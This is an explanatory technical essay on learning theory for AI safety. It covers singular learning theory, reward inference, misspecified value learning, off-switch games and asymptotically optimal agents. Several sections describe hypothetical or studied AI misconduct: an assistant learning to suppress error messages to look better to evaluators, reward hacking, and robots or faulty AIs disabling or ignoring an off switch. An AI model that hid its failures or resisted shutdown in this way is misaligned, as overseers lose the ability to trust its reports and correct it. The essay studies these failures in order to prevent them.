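In a neural network, many parameter settings represent nearly the same solution, and their number affects the posterior. Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, studies this effect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ. The loss of a setting is the average number of nats by which it underpredicts the data. The share of the prior on settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases, so a small λ means that good settings are plentiful. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is usually lower in neural networks,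 where many parameters can change without changing the output.

With n observations, a learner can only distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. The share of the prior that is accurate enough is therefore about n^(−λ), which costs λ ln n nats. If L is the average loss of the solution itself, the total cost is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

and the solution with the lower total has more posterior probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to a choice between a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one.

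Suppose the simple solution has λ = 1 and an excess loss of 0.01, while the complex one has λ = 50 and no excess loss:

| Observations | Simple solution (nats) | Complex solution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 109 | 461 |
| 53,000 | 541 | 544 |
| 100,000 | 1,012 | 576 |

The totals cross at about 53,000 observations. With fixed prior odds of one to a million and an advantage of 0.01 nats per observation, the complex solution would have drawn level after 1,400. Around the crossing, the odds shift from 100 to 1 against the complex solution to 100 to 1 in favour within about 1,000 observations, so testing the system shortly beforehand would give little warning.

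At first, the posterior is right to favor the simple solution, because it predicts better. Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with a correct model has an expected prediction error of about λ/n after n observations. After 1,000 observations, the error is 0.05 for the complex solution and 0.011 for the simple one, including its excess loss. The complex solution predicts better from about 4,900 observations, but the posterior doesn't favor it until 53,000.

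Levine describes a video game in which an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to move right, and went on doing so when the coin was somewhere else. If the coin is always on the right in training, "move right" and "go to the coin" have the same loss, and only λ distinguishes them. With the values above, the odds in favour of "move right" grow as n^49, so more levels of the same kind make matters worse. If 1 per cent of levels put the coin elsewhere and each costs "move right" one nat, its excess loss is 0.01 and the crossing is again at about 53,000 levels. (The intended solution could also be the simpler one, in which case the same effect would help.)

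The formula leaves out smaller terms. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that these can also affect which solution dominates, and that a simple program may dominate at small to moderate n "despite being wrong in the limit". The long delay therefore matters more than the exact figure of 53,000.

### How far trained networks behave like posteriors

Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than by computing a posterior over the parameters. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. Levine calls it a "central open question" whether the theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that these solutions aren't necessarily the most probable under the posterior. Their argument about misaligned solutions depends on the assumption that training passes through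 the same preferences as a posterior does as n grows.

Some evidence supports a connection. Researchers can estimate λ around the solution a network has reached, and in fairly small networks the estimate jumps at certain points in training, as new internal structure forms. Levine also cites a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones in later steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss.

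*Patterning* (2026) tries to apply the connection by choosing training data that raise the λ of an unwanted solution. A bigger question for alignment, listed in UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory*, is whether estimates of λ can predict when a model's honesty will change abruptly. That question is still open. For now, the calculation is good evidence that fitting the data well doesn't guarantee the intended solution, but developers can't use it to work out how much data a particular network needs.

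### Auditing a language model's objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL to infer what a language model was trained to do. They fine-tuned a model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover this reward from pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of features of the text, and the Bradley–Terry model gave the likelihood. They approximated the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

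To test the result, Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the original model using the average reward under the posterior. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and its toxicity fell about as much as under the real classifier. Stopping too early was therefore harmful in this case, though using only the average reward, which discards the posterior's uncertainty, was partly to blame.

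The posterior also became narrower in every round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as progress in identifying the reward, but this evidence is weaker. The log-determinant of the covariance, a measure of the posterior's volume, was −897 for the five-round version and −196 for a single-round version, yet both ranked about 75 per cent of the pairs correctly. The volume also exaggerates the change. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 internal features, and if each has its own weight, the variance of a typical weight is only 29 per cent lower in the five-round version. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference comes from approximating the posterior.

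The uncertainty estimates look more useful. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier alone scored below 0.6. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, but this is partly a consequence of using a linear reward, which makes the variance grow with the squares of the text's features.

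Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had chosen the reward, so they could check their answer against it. An auditor who didn't know a model's objective couldn't do this, and would see the posterior narrow whether or not the true objective was among the candidates.

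## Converging on the wrong values when the model of people is wrong

More data reduce the part of an error that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from bias. For an estimator that averages n independent observations, the mean squared error is

bias² + variance/n,

where the bias is the gap between the estimator's average output and the true value, and the variance is that of a single observation.

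In the first section, someone recorded the tosses of a fair coin and wrote down one tail in ten as heads. The bias is 0.05 and the variance of each recorded toss is 0.2475, so the mean squared error after n tosses is 0.0025 + 0.2475/n. The two terms are about equal after 100 tosses. Increasing to 10,000 tosses divides the second term by 100 but only halves the total, and no number of tosses brings the error below 0.0025.

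In value learning, bias mostly comes from a wrong model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want.

### Nearest in prediction, far away in value

A Bayesian learner with a correct model concentrates its beliefs on the truth, or on the hypotheses that predict the same data. A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes how the data really arise. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. On average, each observation lowers a hypothesis's log-likelihood, relative to that of the true distribution, by the amount of this divergence, so the closest hypotheses end up with nearly all the posterior probability.

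Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very flexible models and added a rate. Their conditions resemble Schwartz's from the previous section. The prior must give enough weight to the area around the nearest hypothesis, and the model mustn't be too complex. Roughly speaking, the posterior then converges to the wrong answer as fast as it would have converged to the right one. Non-Bayesian methods have the same problem, since maximum likelihood leads to the same hypothesis when data are unlimited, as Wu and Uribe (2023) note in *Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference*. They also describe learners that give each observation less than its full weight, which slows convergence but doesn't change the hypothesis they converge to.

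A wrong model can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can converge to the right one even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. But the theorem does not guarantee that a hypothesis that predicts well is also close to the truth in the respects we care about.

The lorry driver of earlier sections makes four exactly even lane choices per trip. The brakes fail in one trip in 250,000, and the driver then has a 99 per cent chance of choosing the hedge over the ditch. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses. The first describes the brake failures correctly but puts every lane choice at 51 to 49. The second describes the lane choices correctly but gives the driver a 99 per cent chance of choosing the ditch. A million trips include about four brake failures, which provide about 18 nats of evidence against the second hypothesis, but the lane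 choices provide about 800 nats in its favour. The learner therefore becomes certain that the driver prefers the ditch. This wouldn't happen if it had also considered a hypothesis that described both the lane choices and the brake failures correctly.

### Raters who want different things

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to turn a gap in reward into a probability of preference. It treats disagreement as noise, so if people split almost evenly, it scores the two answers as almost equally good.

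Suppose 60 per cent of raters gain 1 from A over B, the other 40 per cent lose 10, and all of them always choose the answer that is better for them. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so the learned gap converges to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of A. But A leaves raters worse off than B by 3.4 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). A test on fresh comparisons would not reveal the fault, because the learned model correctly predicts how often A wins.

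More data make the outcome worse here. With 11 raters, a majority chooses B about 25 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, this falls to 2 per cent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. Here it is the rater's identity, but it could also be the rater's instructions or mood. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of mean utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the example, if the 40 per cent lost only 0.1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be exactly the same but mean utility would favour A by 0.56, so the comparisons alone can't settle which option has the higher mean utility.

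Their main theorem identifies what the standard method learns instead. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another one. Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, and its results can depend on which other options are on the ballot. Suppose we add an answer C, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between B and A:

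| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets a higher reward than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included. Ranking B above A is an improvement if the minority loses 10 from A, and a mistake if it loses 0.1.

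Hidden context does less harm when it affects all answers in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility, the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean utility under mild conditions. That assumption is plausible for tired or careless raters, but not for raters with conflicting interests. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and don't want to read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

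Asking people to rate answers on a numerical scale would avoid the impossibility result, because a regression on true utilities converges to their mean. But people can exaggerate their ratings, and Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. A system that follows the mean also gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. Mean utility isn't obviously the right standard, but developers should know that they aren't getting it.

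To fix this, they propose learning a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its learned distribution reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

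The method works as a warning that raters disagree, but it can't show how much is at stake for them. In the two-answer example, a mean gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 and a mean gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10 fit the 60 per cent equally well, and both favour A.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a single evaluator with consistent preferences can mislead a learner if the evaluator doesn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge an AI's behaviour by what they believe happened. If the same events always look the same to these evaluators, and the learner assumes they saw everything, unlimited comparisons lead it to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

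In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and an evaluator reads the log. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, a failure with an error message −1, and a hidden failure −3, so installing normally is worth 1.5 on average and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0. To the evaluator, suppressing errors therefore looks worth 2 − 1.5q on average, which is 1.85 when q = 0.1, instead of the true 0.5. If q is below one third, suppressing errors looks better than installing normally, and the assistant learns to hide its errors.

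Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the AI gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates its results less. For example, an assistant whose successful installations leave no trace in the log may learn to write long reports that nobody wants to read, because a suspicious evaluator would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy must show at least one of these failures if it is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the evaluator.

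Knowing exactly what evaluators believe helps, but it isn't always enough. In the installation example, the log of a success is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. A reward function can fit all the feedback and still teach the assistant to hide errors if it puts a huge value on success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value on ordinary success. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results to luck, because the feedback there didn't determine which policy was best.

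If no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. This is one of the more encouraging results on misspecification, but the bound on the error in the learned values can be loose when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish some outcomes from others.

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs by a list of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute their praise to grasping the ball instead of to hovering in front of it.

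This works if the evaluators' beliefs are varied enough. If they think every polite answer is correct and every rude one wrong, their feedback reveals only the combined value of politeness and correctness. Lang and Forré prove that a model of the evaluator doesn't have to match the evaluator's own features, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and adds no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. The proposal is still theoretical and depends on those features covering the human ones.

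### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values.

How a wrong model of a person affects the inferred values depends on the error. Misjudging a demonstrator's overall reliability only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, but assuming the wrong discount factor γ changes their relative sizes. For example, a person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and one of 2.87 in ten steps. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 infers from this indifference that the later reward is only 1.11. Even assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 makes a reward 100 steps away look about a third of its true size.

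Mistakes about which options people have can also be serious. To an observer who doesn't know the lift is broken, someone who always takes the stairs because of it seems to love stairs, and a thousand more trips only strengthen that impression. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

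Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, without modelling how people make mistakes, and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. Suppose some weighted average of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions with frequencies that differ from the best policy's by 0.1 in total, and the average of their limits, with the same weights, is 0.02. Then the best policy loses at most 0.12 under any remaining reward function, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. A second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, provided that together they rule out every seriously wrong reward function.

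Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard methods can fail on such data. One assumes maximum-entropy demonstrators, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each, some data sets make the new method's error bound arbitrarily small while the standard method's error stays above a fixed constant. The maximum-entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

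The new method still needs correct limits on each demonstrator's loss. If we declare that a demonstrator loses at most 0.01 and the true loss is 0.05, the set of candidate reward functions excludes the true one. New demonstrators cannot restore it because they can only shrink the set. Generous limits avoid this but leave more reward functions to choose from, including a constant one that is useless for planning.

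### What certainty does to an off switch

A machine with the wrong values is less dangerous if people can still correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse when a machine has a reason to allow correction. In their model, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, giving a human the chance to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and the robot being off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

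A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting replaces every negative U with 0. If the robot's belief is normal with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected gain from waiting instead of acting is

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a mean of 1:

| Standard deviation | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
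|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The gain is never negative if the human is rational, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain. A tiny penalty for asking can then outweigh it, and so can human error. The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and they also find that a robot that is certain enough stops deferring to an error-prone human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human has limited rationality.

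The robot becomes this certain by learning. If its initial estimate of U has a standard deviation of 1, and it makes independent observations of U whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of its estimate falls to 0.5 after three observations and 0.25 after fifteen.

This is fine if the robot's belief is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But suppose the robot's belief about an action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while the action is really worth −10. The robot then calculates that the off switch is worth two millionths, when it is worth 10 to the human.

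Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but then it is less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into the objection called fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because people know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from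 them. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now because it expects to do better later with full information.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. At first it is unsure of the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. Once it knows that they like red, it has no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips.

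Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that an AI could become certain of such bad values only if its prior gave the true ones a probability of zero. If the prior left out the true values but included some close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, the result would probably still be much better than people could achieve unaided. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to ask first unless staying on is guaranteed to be harmless.

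Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write will have settled on values far from human ones by then. If an AI did learn the right values, it would be safe because of those values, but people still couldn't correct it.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that nobody can correct. The results on misspecification suggest that it could, even with a good prior. In the example of the raters who disagree about A and B, suppose the learner starts with some probability on the truth, that B is better by 3.4 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this predicts that A wins 3 per cent of comparisons, but A actually wins 60 per cent. A gap of 0.41 in favour of A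 would predict that result, so each comparison shifts the log odds from the truth towards this false value by an average of 1.4 nats. Ten comparisons shift the odds against the truth by a factor of about a million.

Russell's point about values that are nearly right is stronger, since a small loss may be acceptable. But it applies only if the learner ends up close to the truth in value, and the theorems guarantee closeness only in prediction. Yudkowsky's claim that the result would be disastrous is also an unproven forecast.

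### When the error is in the machine's own code

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can defeat the off switch. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In the paper's example, a parameter θ of the human's values is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the AI's reward function contains a sign error that makes the AI calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

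A faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the total is negative whatever instructions the human gives. Adding a shutdown option makes no difference, because the faulty AI calculates that obeying would be a mistake.

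The earlier theorems don't apply, because they assume that the AI has the correct posterior over θ and the correct reward function. Carey argues that people want an off switch precisely for cases in which such assumptions fail. If the AI has a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the AI disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. This requires one small part of the system to work correctly, instead of the entire model of human values.

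However, the hard-coded rule fails if the AI can avoid situations where the human can use the switch. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Carey also tries a reward that, once the AI reaches the switch, exactly offsets what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

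Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, show that deference can break down without any such error. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human orders a shutdown after the first proposal, the robot does better by staying on and proposing something else. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, because a shutdown order then implies that no other action is worth proposing. Human mistakes and the burden of answering questions cause further failures.

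Freedman and Gleave are less pessimistic than Carey about the consequences. Any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and few people would want a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. In their examples, the robots that disobey mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest studying degrees of correctability. However, their robots have accurate models of the human, while Carey's faulty AI doesn't pause because it has no doubt that the risky action is best.

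*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent's obedience shouldn't depend on its estimate of what people want. It proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can guarantee all of a standard list of requirements for accepting correction. The agent would instead have separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with those for safety, including shutdown, above the task. An order to stop would then take priority over the task, however certain the agent was of the task's value. But the designers would still have to specify or learn the safety objectives correctly, and a misspecified objective at the top would override everything below it.

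## Agents that become optimal in the limit and the mistakes they cannot undo

Even an agent with the right reward function can do lasting harm while it learns how the world works. Suppose it sees its true reward after every action and one of its hypotheses about the world is correct, which rules out the faults discussed in the previous section. It still has to explore, and it can't undo some of its actions. Several theorems guarantee that such an agent eventually does as well as possible, but only given the situation its earlier actions have left it in.

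### Three kinds of optimality in the limit

The theorems cover a much wider range of environments than Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, which can both depend on the entire history so far. The environment never restarts. The agent has to cope with every environment in some class, typically all those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

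The value V^π of a policy π at step t is a weighted average of its expected rewards from then on, with the discount factors as weights, so a reward of 1 at every future step gives a value of 1. V* is the highest value that any policy could have from the same history in the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V^π shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. They define a strong and a weak version, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds optimality in mean:

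- **Strong:** the gap goes to 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to 0 with probability 1.
- **In mean:** the expected gap goes to 0.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends on them tends to zero. An agent that is optimal in mean can too, as long as the probability of making one at each step tends to zero over time.

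Even a strongly optimal agent can keep making mistakes forever, because V^π averages over the agent's own random choices. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t can be strongly optimal, but its random actions almost surely never stop, like the daily blunders in the first section.

### What deterministic agents can't do

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discounting is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down", since each run pulls its value below 0.5. But another environment could be identical until then, and afterwards give a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows a long enough run of them. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 0.5 or less even though it could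 get at least 0.75.

A computable deterministic policy can't even be weakly optimal. The environment can run a copy of the agent's program, predict its next action and give a reward of 1 only for other actions, so the agent never gets any reward.

The third obstacle is farsightedness. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies between t and 2t, so the agent's horizon grows with its age. At step one million, it cares mainly about the next few million steps. Some options only pay off after a run as long as this horizon, and testing one from step t to step 2t takes up half of the agent's life up to that point. Its average performance therefore never settles at the optimum, and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

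With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It keeps a list of all the environments in the class and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. Only about 100 of its first million steps are part of these bursts. If the environment it is relying on leads it to act badly, some sequence of actions would expose the error, and a random burst will eventually try that sequence.

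An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually can take extremely long to do so. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the value. Suppose only one sequence of 44 choices between two actions would expose the agent's error. A long enough burst of random actions finds that sequence about once in 18 trillion attempts. Since the expected number of bursts by step n is only about ln n, finding it takes on the order of e^(18 trillion) steps.

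### Agents that explore in order to learn

A Bayes-optimal agent can fail to be weakly optimal, even though it weighs the benefit of information against the reward it gives up to get it. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which is idealised and gives every computable environment some prior probability, with more for those that have shorter programs. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, conjectured that it was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. AIXI can decide that its current strategy is good enough and stop exploring.

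Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the first step is worth 0.59, more than the first action's 0.5. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the rewards begin at step 1,000.

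BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds deliberate exploration to Bayes-optimal behavior. It calculates how much it could expect to learn over its horizon, measured by the KL divergence of its later beliefs from its present ones. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, it follows the most informative plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. If its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rarer.

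A Thompson sampling agent samples one environment from the posterior, acts for a whole horizon as if it were the true one, and then samples again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) established convergence under very general conditions, and Leike proves optimality in mean for any countable class that contains the truth. If a sampled environment predicts too much reward, the agent discovers this by acting on it. Acting on an environment that predicts too little may not reveal the error. But the true environment keeps some probability, so the agent also keeps sampling environments like it, and then receives more reward than the pessimistic ones predicted.

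Learning this way can sacrifice a lot of reward. In one of Leike's examples, a slot machine has 101 arms, of which one pays 0.99, one pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always plays the 0.99 arm earns a total of 1 less than it would from the best arm, while Thompson sampling earns about 50 less.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed the first strongly optimal agent, Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. To explore, Inq considers at each step the most informative plans of every length m, including plans it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of such a plan with a probability proportional to the plan's expected information, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Inq never commits to a whole plan, because each commitment would lower its value. For a three-step plan, the maximum is 1/36 per step, so Inq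 deliberately completes the plan at most once in about 47,000 opportunities.

Since there is only a finite amount to learn, Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero. By then its predictions are nearly right for every plan it might follow, including those it rejects, so its choices are nearly optimal. Inq avoids the 2011 result because it explores at random. A deterministic agent loses value whenever it explores, whereas Inq can make the expected loss as small as necessary and still explore again later.

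| Agent | Optimality | Horizon it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | weak, in deterministic environments | fixed |
| BayesExp | weak | may grow, but more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | any |
| Inq | strong | bounded |

Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal. Inq can be computable for smaller classes of environments, but not for the full class, where Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, random or not, can be strongly optimal. In tests on a 20-by-20 grid, an approximate version of Inq found rewards faster than Thompson sampling and about as fast as BayesExp.

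### Two levers

Suppose an agent has two levers. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The agent has never tried the other, and pulling it is irreversible. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the good world and 0 in the bad world, whatever it does next.

In the good world, an agent that never pulls the untried lever has a value of 0.5 when it could have 1. To be asymptotically optimal there, in any of the three senses, it must eventually pull the lever with probability 1. The two worlds look identical until it does, so it also eventually pulls the lever with probability 1 in the bad world. After that it gets no reward forever, but no policy could do better from there. V* is therefore 0, the gap between V* and the agent's value is 0, and the agent counts as optimal.

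Exploring less often doesn't avoid this. If the agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t at each step from the second onwards, the chance that it hasn't pulled it by step n is 1/n, which goes to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never pulling the lever, but then it isn't asymptotically optimal in the good world. An asymptotically optimal agent can delay pulling the lever for as long as its designers like, but it can't reduce the chance that it eventually does.

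A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the good world a probability of 0.3 values the untried lever at 0.3 and the safe one at 0.5, so it pulls the safe one. Doing so gives it no evidence about which world it is in, so its beliefs never change and it never tries the other lever. This is optimal from the first step in the bad world, but in the good world the agent stays 0.5 below the optimal value for ever.

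No agent does well in both worlds. One that never pulls the untried lever has a regret of 0.5 per step in the good world, and one that pulls it immediately has the same regret in the bad world. An agent that decides by a coin toss has an expected regret of 0.25 per step in each world, or 250,000 over a million steps. Leike uses a similar pair of worlds to show that, in general environments, no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time.

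The Bayes-optimal agent's caution seems more sensible than pulling the lever on principle, but it depends entirely on the figure of 0.3; with 0.6, the agent would pull the lever immediately. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the same point about AIXI in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*: its prior may keep it away from traps or lead it into them. A bad prior can also make an agent far too cautious. Leike describes an agent that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, worse than guessing, because its prior makes any change of policy look likely to end in a permanent reward of 0.

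An agent can avoid relying on a single prior by choosing the action with the best worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents. Given the two levers, an agent following this rule always picks the safe one. It would do so even if 99 in 100 levers like the other one were good, which is too cautious if the bad outcome is only disappointing.

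### Why such an agent tries everything

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues extends the problem from a single lever to far more complicated environments. Under one assumption, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either see any given event happen or lose access to it. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's own destruction.

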